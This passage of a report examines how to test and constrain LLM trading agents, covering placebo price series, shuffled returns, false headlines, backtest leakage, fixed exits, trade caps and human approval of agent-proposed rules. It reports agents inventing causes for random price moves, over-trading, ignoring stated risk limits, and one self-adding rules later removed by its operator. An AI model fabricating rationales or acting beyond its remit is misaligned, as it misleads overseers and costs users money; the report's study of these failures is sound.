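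A placebo can also expose a faulty measure. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested forecasting models on American stock-index futures. A trivial rule that predicts prices will return to their average scored an impressive +0.35 on one rank-correlation measure. The rule scored about 95% as high on placebo series with random directions, even though there was nothing to predict.

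The fault can also lie in the harness. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, recommends running the complete trading system, from data preparation to final positions, in five artificial markets. In one of them, prices make small moves back and forth between the buying and selling price, a pattern that looks predictable but offers no real profit. A system that makes significant profits there probably has an error, such as filling orders at prices that are no longer available. Nikolopoulos calls the audit a stress test and not a certification, since a system that passes may still have no edge.

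An agent that never trades would pass a test that uses only random prices, so researchers also need a series with a planted signal to see whether the agent responds to a real pattern. In Upadhyay's version, each price change repeats the direction of the last with probability 0.5 + *δ*. If prices move by 50 basis points and *δ* is 0.3, trading in the direction of the last change earns 2 × 0.3 × 50 = 30 basis points on average, well above a round-trip cost of 11. A weak signal is not useful here, because even a forecaster that knew the rule failed Upadhyay's detection test when *δ* was 0.05 or below.

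### Step 2: real returns in shuffled order

Shuffling past returns keeps every real value, including rare crashes that a simulation might miss, but destroys their order. *Synchronization Reveals Market Structure That Classical Randomness Tests Cannot Detect* (2026) used shuffling as a control on cryptocurrency data, on the principle that a real effect should vanish or reverse after shuffling, while one caused by a bookkeeping error should remain.

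Shuffling returns also breaks up volatile periods, which can make the test misleading. *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets* (2026) used a more elaborate scrambling that kept the simple link between successive returns but destroyed volatility clustering. After this scrambling, five of the 11 non-cryptocurrency series passed the study's test for predictability, compared with three before it. Shuffling whole days instead of single returns preserves more of the clustering, but it leaves any signal within the day intact.

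Another limitation is that shuffling doesn't change the total return. A coin that gained 10% over a month still gains 10% in any order, so an agent that buys and holds makes the same profit on the placebo. Subtracting the average return before shuffling solves this.

Shuffling tests measure different things depending on what researchers shuffle. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) shuffled its system's scores among the stocks and left the market data unchanged. The strength of the rank correlation between scores and returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004. This suggests that the original scores held some information about which stocks would do well, but the correlation would also have fallen if the model had remembered that information from training.

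### Step 3: hidden names and dates

A model that sees the name Bitcoin beside invented prices may notice that the prices are wrong, so the test needs to hide names in both the placebo and the real data. A further run on real data with the names visible shows how the names affect the model's trading. In KTD-Fin, hiding names and dates made one model trade far more and two others slightly more. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs on American stocks with and without names. In 38 pairs, the portfolio moved more closely with the market when the names were visible, mainly because the agent held more stock.

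Masking an asset's identity often doesn't stop a model from recognising it. When Dehkordi and colleagues asked commercial models to pick each hidden company from four in the same industry, the models were right in 62–74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. So an agent that behaves differently on real and placebo data may have recognised the real asset rather than found a signal. Asking the agent to guess the asset after each run helps to distinguish these explanations. But *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed guess doesn't prove the model has no memory of the period, because a different question might have brought it out.

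### Step 4: the same situation with a false headline

Researchers save a complete prompt and add one made-up headline, changing nothing else. If the agent buys more often with the headline than without it, the headline changed its orders, whether or not the agent mentions it in its rationale. *TradeTrap* (2025) used a similar method to test how disturbances to an agent's data, reasoning or memory spread to its trades.

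Buying after a false headline that reports good news doesn't show that an agent trades on noise, because the agent can't know that the headline is false, and good news can be a sensible reason to buy. A better test uses headlines that could not explain the price movement, because they concern an unrelated asset or are time-stamped after the movement. An agent that names such a headline as the cause has invented an explanation.

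A run without the headlines is essential for telling whether an agent is reacting to news or to prices. Wang's agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had recently received bad news and 20.3% of the others. When Wang hid the headlines, the agents still sold 31.2% of the holdings with bad news, so they were reacting to the prices.

### Step 5: repeated runs of one situation

An agent may give one order when it could easily have given several others. Barton and colleagues measured this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models. They replayed 416 situations from seven days of DXAP's trading and scored each decision by how far it fell short of the best achievable result. The three models' average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, so the test showed no difference in decision quality.

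The researchers then removed the option to stay out of the market and repeated each situation three times, with 280 cases in all. Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in roughly 90–95%. For comparison, a model that gives its most common answer 87% of the time would change at least once over three runs in about 35% of cases, and one that gives it 40% of the time would do so in about 94%.

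A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because several trades may suit the same strategy. An agent could also make the same choice every time and be wrong. In this replay, the choices ranked between the 49th and 51st percentiles of those available, where random choice would average the 50th, and the variation had no measurable cost. But if an agent would have bought a different coin on a repeated run, its stated reason for buying this one can't fully explain the choice.

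### Step 6: "no identifiable cause" and "hold"

In the last step, the form accepts "no identifiable cause" as a reason in half of the runs and requires a cause in the other half. If the agent names far fewer causes when it has the choice, the requirement was producing many of them. If its orders are the same in both halves, that is evidence that those causes weren't driving its trades.

The agent also needs the option to hold. Without it, as in the repeated part of Barton and colleagues' replay, the trade rate is 100% by design and can't reveal over-trading. Holding should take no more effort than trading, so both answers should require the same fields. Researchers should run this step on the planted signal too, because an agent that always answers "no identifiable cause" may only have learned a safe phrase.

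### What to count

Four measures cover both what the agent writes and what it does:

- The rate of causal claims is the share of calls in which the agent names a cause for a price movement. "Up 1.4% in four hours" is a description, and "up because large buyers are accumulating" is a causal claim.
- The trade rate is the share of calls that end in an order to buy or sell.
- Turnover is the value of all purchases and sales divided by the value of the account, over a fixed number of calls.
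- Stated confidence is the average score that the agent attaches to its decisions.

For each measure, the useful figure is the difference between its values on real and placebo data. A 25% trade rate means little by itself, but a rate of 25% on real prices and 5% on random ones shows that the agent can tell them apart.

Only the causal claims in the agent's rationales need interpretation. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had a second model label whether each rationale cited news, prices or the agent's own holdings, and a similar labeller could identify causal claims. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that model-based monitors can rely on surface cues. The labeller shouldn't be told which data the agent saw, and people should check a sample of its labels.

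### Reading a result

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two imaginary agents each face 1,000 independent situations of each kind. Names are hidden, and each agent is free to hold and to name no cause.

| Invented example | Causal claims | Trade rate | Turnover per 100 calls | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, random walks | 92% | 24% | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| Agent A, real prices | 93% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.72 |
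| Agent A, planted signal | 93% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Agent B, random walks | 90% | 6% | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Agent B, real prices | 91% | 7% | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Agent B, planted signal | 94% | 31% | 1.8 | 0.70 |

Agent A trades one percentage point more often on real prices than on random walks, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5 points. An agent that trades equally often on both kinds of data is not responding to signal when it decides whether to trade. It might still choose the direction well, so the researchers should check how many of its orders on the series with a planted trend follow that trend. If about half do, the agent is ignoring the signal altogether.

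Agent B also trades about equally often on real prices and random walks, but it trades five times as often when prices contain a strong signal. The most likely explanation is that the real prices held no signal that B could detect, so it mostly stayed out of the market.

Both agents invent causes for random movements about nine times in ten, but only A trades heavily on random data. If the harness calls the agents every five minutes and each order costs 5.5 basis points, A would lose about 9% of its account to fees in 30 days of random prices, and B about 1.4%. Someone who read only the rationales could not tell which agent would lose more. The table doesn't show why A trades, and to find out, researchers would have to edit A's reasons before it places its orders.

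### Why profit is a weak test

It would be simpler to wait and see whether the agent makes money, but this takes far too long. Suppose an agent has a true edge of *e* = 10 basis points per trade, and the results of single trades have a standard deviation of *σ* = 200. For an 80% chance of detecting the edge with a one-sided 5% test, the number of independent trades has to be

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × *σ* / *e*)² ≈ 2,470

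An agent that makes one trade a day would need almost seven years. An edge of 10 basis points would still not cover the 11 basis points that a round trip costs at the rate Barton and colleagues use.

That figure also assumes that trades are independent. Treating trades from the same day as independent made Barton and colleagues' margins of error about 2.5 times too small. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trades, so correcting for an error of that size multiplies the number of trades needed by 2.5², to about 15,400.

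A placebo test is much cheaper. Detecting a difference between trade rates of 20% and 25% with the same reliability takes about 860 independent situations of each kind. The 416-situation replay cost $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model, so the whole comparison would cost about $34.

Short contests also make ordinary market gains look like skill. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) see "genuine reasoning ability" in two months of live results on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Their best result on Tesla shares was a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, against 6.00 for buying and holding. Over two months, such a ratio has a standard error of about 2.5. The error of the difference is smaller because both followed the same stock, but 6.47 was the best result from several agents and models, which makes a lead by chance more likely. The agent earned 41%, less than the 47% from holding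 the stock, and the paper's formula for returns leaves out trading costs.

Yu and colleagues used returns more cleverly, replacing each day's portfolio with the one the agent had chosen several days earlier. If the decisions were random, the delay shouldn't affect returns. On the prediction market Polymarket, longer delays lowered returns by about 2%, but on American stocks, two-day-old portfolios did very slightly better than current ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't guessing. The stock result hardly supports this conclusion, and all 21 models traded through the same 50 days.

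### Days, identical agents and repeated looks

Barton and colleagues now follow 17 method rules that they say they learned from their own retractions and failed claims. One is to treat the market day, never the single trade, as the unit of evidence. Xu and colleagues note that repeated runs show how much the agent's choices vary but don't create a new market history, so they can't substitute for more market days.

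Another rule is to compare any difference between two configurations with the difference between identical ones. When the researchers ran prompt templates that matched byte for byte, the results ended about $3,500 apart. A new prompt that beats the old one by $2,000 may therefore be no better. Timing alone can also change results. In one case, two copies of the same trading plan ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

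The laboratory has retracted three results. One was an apparent edge in a class of Hyperliquid contracts, which came from a timestamp error. The other two were claims that only a certain strategy type or version of the system made money. The researchers rejected both within an hour of checking which days each group had traded on, and this check is now one of the rules.

Testing repeatedly as data come in causes a subtler problem. One of the laboratory's *p*-values was 0.0067 at first, then 0.19, then 0.0277. Anyone who stopped at the first or last of these would have called the result significant. If an agent has no edge and someone tests it at five equally spaced times, the chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test.

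Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, describe a test that stays valid however often someone looks. It starts with one unit of imaginary capital and bets a fraction *λ* of it each day that the day's score *X* will be positive:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ*X*ₜ)

The score must lie between −1 and 1, and the test must fix the bet before the score is known. If there is no edge, the capital can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The disadvantage is that the test is slow. Qu and colleagues applied it to stock-picking rules proposed by software agents. In their ten-year test on Chinese stocks, a rule that really worked took about 500 trading days to pass.

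Trying many versions of an agent creates the same risk as looking many times. In Nikolopoulos's simulations of strategies that traded on pure noise, the best of 10 looked statistically significant 40% of the time, and the best of 50 did so 92% of the time. On fresh data, these winners did no better than any other random strategy. Dehkordi and colleagues guarded against this risk by choosing their model using only 2025 data and then testing it on 2026 data. The daily correlation between its forecasts and returns fell from 0.065 in 2025 to 0.020 in 2026, no longer clearly different from zero.

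### Backtests in which the model knows the ending

A backtest, which replays past markets, gives researchers many more days to work with, but a language model may have read about those days in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. In a separate test, showing the model real names didn't improve its forecasts, so it doesn't always use what it remembers, though another prompt might still lead it to do so.

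Backtest data can also include information that was not yet available at the time of the trade. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears to precede the market's close at 16:00. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company results and bet against it after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade with date matching, but lost 6.7 when each headline became available only after its publication and the trade took place at the next opening.

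Wang tests for such leaks by replacing everything after a chosen day with random data and checking that the agent's earlier prompts stay exactly the same. The test caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision, but it missed 12 when the days were at fixed points in the period.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models. None fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, or what trading would cost. They chose the studies by hand, so the result doesn't show how common these gaps are across the field, and poor documentation doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Live trading prevents a model from using information about the future, but the same day can't be tested twice. Newly simulated random walks also prevent this, because nobody could have trained a model on their outcomes.

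### Fill rules that reorder a ranking

A backtest also depends on assumptions about when each order fills and at what price. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested the effect of these assumptions on five language models and seven simple trading rules, using identical simulated prices. One setting filled every order immediately, at close to the displayed price. A more realistic one added a delay, extra costs and a chance that an order would fail.

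In calm markets, the rankings under these two settings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, which means about 91% of pairs of competitors stayed in the same order. In volatile markets the correlation was only 0.21, which means about 60% of pairs stayed in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Every language model moved up two to seven places under the realistic setting, and DeepSeek went from ninth to second.

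This was an extreme case, with two assets and only 12 decisions per run. The uncertainty ranges of the two correlations also overlap. With ten assets and nearly the same competitors, the volatile-market correlation was 0.85. But many public contests are also short and involve few assets. Subtracting an estimated cost from each score doesn't correct the ranking, since a competitor's own costs explained almost none of its change in rank. Xue recommends rerunning every competitor under at least one other plausible set of fill rules and reporting how much the ranking changes.

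## What reduces invented reasons and needless trades?

Reducing an agent's invented reasons may not reduce its trading, and a measure can cut its losses without changing the explanations it writes. Few studies measure both effects, and developers often change several things at once. They can change the prompt, the software that handles orders, how much the model decides, or who has to approve its decisions.

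### Changing the prompt

Models invent some reasons because they misread the prompt. Nof1's prompt at first listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the lists in the opposite direction, even though the prompt explained the order, and so mistook falling prices for rising ones. Putting the oldest value first fixed the error. Forbidding invented rules in the prompt and reminding the model to consider alternative explanations have both reduced what models make up, but nobody counted the trades this prevented.

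Nof1 rewrote its prompt because of over-trading, and the new version required an exit plan with a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition that would void the plan. Such a plan can help an agent wait for a larger price movement instead of closing at the first small gain, so it needs to be right less often to cover its fees.

Claude kept to its Bitcoin plan through hundreds of calls, but other models were less consistent. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro more often overrode its plan and closed early. A small Qwen model set a profit target labeled "+0.5%" at a price only 0.3% above its entry, later identified the mismatch, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

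The new prompt also encouraged fewer and larger positions, which saves fees only if total volume falls. At 9 basis points per round trip, twenty round trips of $5,000 and four of $25,000 both cost $90. But if the trades are independent and the result of each has a standard deviation of 2%, the total has a standard deviation of about $447 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so the agent takes more than twice the risk for the same fees. If the positions are leveraged, the agent also risks liquidation.

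Nof1 also tied position size to the model's stated confidence, which makes sense only if confidence predicts results. In its trial runs, Qwen 3's stated confidence was routinely the highest and GPT-5's the lowest, with no apparent link to performance.

Barton and colleagues had more success with wording that urged restraint in general terms. In their comparison of prompt templates, it scored 0.52 points higher, with an uncertainty range from 0.16 to 0.97. Agents with this wording also intervened least often, and templates whose agents intervened more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.72). The researchers call the result provisional because they have had to retract similar findings. Their agents lost money on the average trade, so wording that made them act less would probably have helped even if their reasoning was no better.

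More information did not measurably help. In one comparison, adding 770,000 tokens (word fragments) of context changed the score by −0.46 points, with a range from −2.93 to +1.75.

### Stating a risk without acting on it

The same laboratory tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to work out, before entering a trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. For a purchase, this distance is roughly

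1 / leverage − maintenance margin

where the maintenance margin is the smallest deposit that the exchange tolerates, as a fraction of the position. With five times leverage and the 0.4% that DXAP's simulation used, the distance is 19.6%. That is about 13 times a normal day's movement in the calmest group of contracts, but only a little over twice a normal day's movement in the most volatile group. An agent that acted on this calculation would have used less leverage in volatile contracts.

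The agents chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated the distance, and positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often (5.8%, compared with 1.2% of those without).

The agents often ignored the requirement and in effect chose when to comply, so these figures don't show that the calculation did harm. Since position sizes were the same, the extra liquidations may have come from which contracts the agents picked or how long they held them.

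The calculation probably failed because the user's settings had already largely determined the leverage. Each step up the five-level risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4. Barton and colleagues conclude that developers should favor "mechanism over exhortation", changing the software around the model instead of asking the model to behave differently. That is a good rule for leverage but too broad in general, because in DX Terminal Pro new wording alone put the activity levels back in order.

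### Fixed exits

The best-measured remedy in Barton and colleagues' data is to attach automatic exits to each position when it opens that close it after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Compared with what the agents did, these exits improved the result by 39.0 basis points per position, with a range from 21.3 to 56.5.

About 60% of the improvement came from preventing very large losses. The fixed exits would have saved an average of 717 basis points on each of the 205 positions that ended in liquidation. Without those positions, the improvement was 16.6 basis points.

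Fixed exits can't create an edge. On a random walk, the price reaches the target before the stop one time in three, and the expected result before fees is

⅓ × 4% − ⅔ × 2% = 0

Any other exit rule would also average zero. The improvement therefore suggests that the agents' losing positions tended to keep losing during those seven weeks, and the improvement may be smaller in another period. None of the 16 exit policies the researchers tried was profitable. The best lost 9.5 basis points per position, although its range included a small profit.

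The profit target may help less than expected, because most of the gains the agents missed were probably luck that they could not have recognised in time. Within a day of entry, the price had moved at least 3% in the agent's favour in 43.2% of positions, and nearly half of these positions still closed at a loss. But a random walk with the volatility of these contracts would move that far in about 42% of cases.

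The exits also don't change the agent's reasons for entering. An agent can still buy because of the same imaginary breakout and lose less money on it. Once a stop has closed the position, the agent can buy again and pay another fee. Comparing different exits for the same entries can't measure these repeat trades or their fees. In a falling market, a real stop-loss also often fills at a lower price than the one used in DXAP's simulation.

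Protective exit orders can fail to be placed. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without them. Barton and colleagues recommend using a single order to open a position and set its protective exit, so that neither can happen without the other.

### Caps, volatility and a last check

A trade cap limits the fees an agent can pay, regardless of its reasoning. If the agent can use leverage, the cap has to limit total trading volume as well as the number of trades.

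Caps on order size guard against a different error, sending too much at once. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000. A size cap would have stopped the transfer. Neither kind of cap distinguishes good trades from bad ones, and an agent may use up its daily allowance on the first patterns it sees. Since agents in DX Terminal Pro treated loose percentages as targets, enforcing a cap in code without mentioning it in the prompt may be safer.

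Closing a position usually reduces risk, so trading limits shouldn't prevent it. The AllPath trading system (Zhang, 2026) limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day, but its value limits never block orders that close an option position.

Volatility-scaled sizing changes the position according to how much the price normally moves. If a normal day should change the agent's margin by at most 10%, the leverage is

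10% / normal daily movement

This gives about 6.6 in DXAP's calmest group of contracts and 1.2 in its most volatile group, where the agents used 5.0 in both. The software also has to limit the size of the position, or an agent could keep the same position and put up a larger deposit. Scaling calls for smaller positions in more volatile contracts, but DXAP's agents took somewhat larger ones, with a median of $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling but report no test of it. It would reduce the damage from a bad trade but wouldn't help the agent choose better trades, and it relies on recent volatility, which can be a poor guide just before a crash.

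A program can also screen finished orders. In a provisional test, the researchers had a small model read each order along with the situation, then flagged the riskiest tenth. This caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method based on 25 ordinary measurements. Nearly 90% of the flagged orders would have been false alarms. The small model added nothing until it read the order, so the screen can stop or shrink a dangerous order but can't warn the agent beforehand.

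### A no-trade band

Unlike these limits, a no-trade band takes trading costs into account. It rejects every order whose expected gain is smaller than the cost of opening and closing the position.

With DXAP's round-trip cost of 11 basis points, it would be a mistake to accept every forecast above 11, because models tend to forecast movements that are much too large. The developer first has to check past forecasts and estimate *k*, the average movement that actually followed for each basis point of forecast. The software then allows a trade only if

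*k* × |forecast| > 11

Suppose *k* is 0.2, a made-up value:

| Model's forecast (basis points) | Expected gain | After the fee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 6 | −5 | Hold |
| +50 | 10 | −1 | Hold |
| +70 | 14 | +3 | Buy |
| −80 | 16 | +5 | Bet on a fall |

The band runs from −55 to +55, five times as wide as a band based on the fee alone. The same cost applies when an agent exchanges one coin for another. The agent pays once to sell the old coin and once to buy the new one. It would eventually have to pay to sell either coin, so the switch adds only those two charges, and the new coin has to outperform the old one by more than 11 basis points to cover them.

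If *k* is zero, no forecast is large enough for the agent to trade. Qwen3-32B's forecasts of monthly stock returns would not have passed, because higher forecasts went with slightly lower returns. The agent could still invent as many explanations as before, but they would cost no money because it would not trade on them.

*k* is hard to estimate. A few lucky weeks can make it look positive, and its value may change with the market or the model. The band also fails if the agent learns the threshold and raises its forecasts to clear it. Neither Nof1 nor Barton and colleagues report a test of such a band, so the argument for it is based on arithmetic.

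### Letting the model read and a rule decide

A more thorough change takes the trading decision away from the model. The model reads a company announcement and fills in a form with the type of event, the time of publication, the figures and the sentence they came from. It is allowed to answer "not stated". A program checks that the sentence appears in the announcement. A fixed rule then triggers a trade only if prices moved by more than the trading cost after similar past announcements.

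Many brokerage firms already use models mainly for reading. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, reports in the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report that its members most commonly use models to summarise and extract information.

With this design, the stated reason for a trade is faithful because the rule produced the order, and anyone can rerun the rule to check. The reason may still be bad, but a rule is easier to test than a model's judgement, and many rules will fail. The earnings rule that Wang tested looked profitable only when the test ignored the time of publication, so a developer who tested it properly would not have used it.

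The design loses much of what makes a language model attractive to traders. A rule needs many past examples, so it is of little use for an event that has happened only once or twice. It also can't follow a user's loosely worded strategy or detect that an apparently familiar announcement is unusual. Extraction can fail too, especially if the form has no room for the caveats around a headline figure. The rule itself may reflect a chance pattern in noise, particularly if someone tested fifty rules before choosing it.

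A fixed rule offers less protection if the model can rewrite it. AllPath checks its trading rules every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, with no model involved. But a model reviews the rules every night and proposes changes, so an invented reason can become a rule that the program follows exactly.

### What a human reviewer caught

AllPath, a personal trading agent, shows what happens to such changes with and without human approval. It has run on a simulated brokerage account at live market prices since August 2026. Each strategy is a file containing a reason for holding the position and rules for buying and selling. After the market closes, the agent reviews the day and may propose changes to the reason and the rules. It can't give itself permission to trade without approval, and it can't switch off a strategy's monitoring.

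For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal from the nightly review needed the operator's approval, and the operator approved four and rejected two. For the next five weeks, proposals took effect automatically if they passed the code checks, and all 56 passed. The checks verify that a change applies to the current version of the file and affects only the permitted parts. They were never designed to test whether a new rule was wise.

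The first proposal was clearly useful. The agent found that somebody had entered position limits as percentages in a system that stored them as decimals, so a limit of "12" allowed a position of 1,200% of the account. The operator approved the correction.

Both rejected proposals came after a price had risen so far that the strategy's planned purchases at lower prices were out of reach. The agent proposed buying near the current price and described this as a retest of a support level (a price at which buyers had stepped in before) rather than chasing momentum. Zhang considers the argument coherent. The operator rejected it because he believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and that the price would come back down. The operator, who is also the paper's first author, wrote this explanation from memory two to three weeks later, so it may not fully describe how he decided.

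This case shows that a reviewer with an independent view of the market can reject a well-written proposal that passes every code check, though it does not establish who was right about the shares.

During the automatic period, the agent added 19 rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the removed rules were copies of one rule about selling options, which the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. The operator sometimes reorganised strategies for other reasons, so a removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad. But each rule could have triggered trades before it was removed. Requiring approval in advance avoids that risk but takes longer. The operator's six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, which is acceptable for a change of strategy but too slow for an agent that trades every few minutes.

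Zhang doesn't report returns or count how many trades the rejected or removed rules would have caused. The study had one operator and no real money at stake, so it can't show that human approval reduces over-trading.

### Can a good explanation weaken the review?

A reviewer may rely on the agent's rationale to summarize the evidence, but the rationale can be selective. For example, someone who read only Claude's justification for buying Bitcoin would have had no reason to ask about the negative four-hour MACD. Fluent writing may also make a proposal seem more carefully researched than it is.

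This is plausible, but the trading studies don't test it. AllPath's operator approved 53 of the 57 changes that came through the chat channel, all of which required human approval. He may have been easily persuaded, but many of the proposals probably began with his own requests. The 11 rules he later removed aren't evidence of persuasion either, because they took effect without his approval.

A direct test would give reviewers proposed orders based on random price data and show only half of the reviewers the agent's rationale. If that half approved more orders, the rationale would have weakened the review, because no order based on such data deserves approval.

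A developer could show reviewers the data and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the agent's rationale. AllPath's approval screen does part of this by showing the price when the order was triggered, the current price and the difference between them, so the operator can see whether the reason for the order is out of date.

Screens can also mislead reviewers. Four of AllPath's strategies once stayed in draft status for days with their stop-losses inactive, while every page displayed them normally. The operator found the problem by hand, and the system now labels such strategies "not monitored".

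### What regulators check

American rules on automated orders mostly concern the order rather than the reason for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market-access rule in 2010 and explained it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The rule requires a broker with direct access to a stock exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. It covers orders from both people and programs. The broker must normally keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

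None of these checks tests the reason for a trade, so an agent that places forty modest orders a day because of imaginary breakouts could pass all of them. The rule also applies only to securities, not to ordinary futures contracts, and only to brokers with access to the market. It would not normally apply to an agent that trades cryptocurrency directly on an exchange such as Hyperliquid.

The EU's MiFID II directive also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. Britain kept this requirement when it left the EU.

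Guidance from FINRA comes closer to addressing the reasons an agent gives. FINRA warns that an agent's many reasoning steps can make a result hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording the model version and having people review the results. Such records would help an auditor find invented reasons, but FINRA only suggests keeping them. Its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a firm uses. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, Ruppert lists agents that trade among the types firms are starting to explore, and states that the post creates no new requirements.

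FINRA went further in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors. It suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. Taken literally, the last suggestion would stop a broker's own agents from placing orders.

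### Who bears the loss

In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers' agents place orders on its brokerage platform, with safety controls and a live feed of their activity. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer has deposited there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This limits the total loss, but an agent can still lose the whole deposit through fees and bad trades.

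If that happens, the customer will probably bear the loss. Finder compared the published terms of five American platforms and found that all place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood also states in its terms that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect. Its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. This might show that the agent disobeyed, but it doesn't by itself entitle the customer to compensation.

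The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which insures American brokerage accounts, pays up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets are missing. It doesn't pay when an agent at a solvent broker buys a share that falls or makes a trade the customer never wanted.

Brokers' terms may not free them from all responsibility. In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote that the disclaimers leave the legal responsibility of brokers, AI developers and investors unclear. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's legal duties, what liability the agent's developer has, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on hallucinated information. The last question is the closest any of these documents comes to addressing invented reasons for trades.
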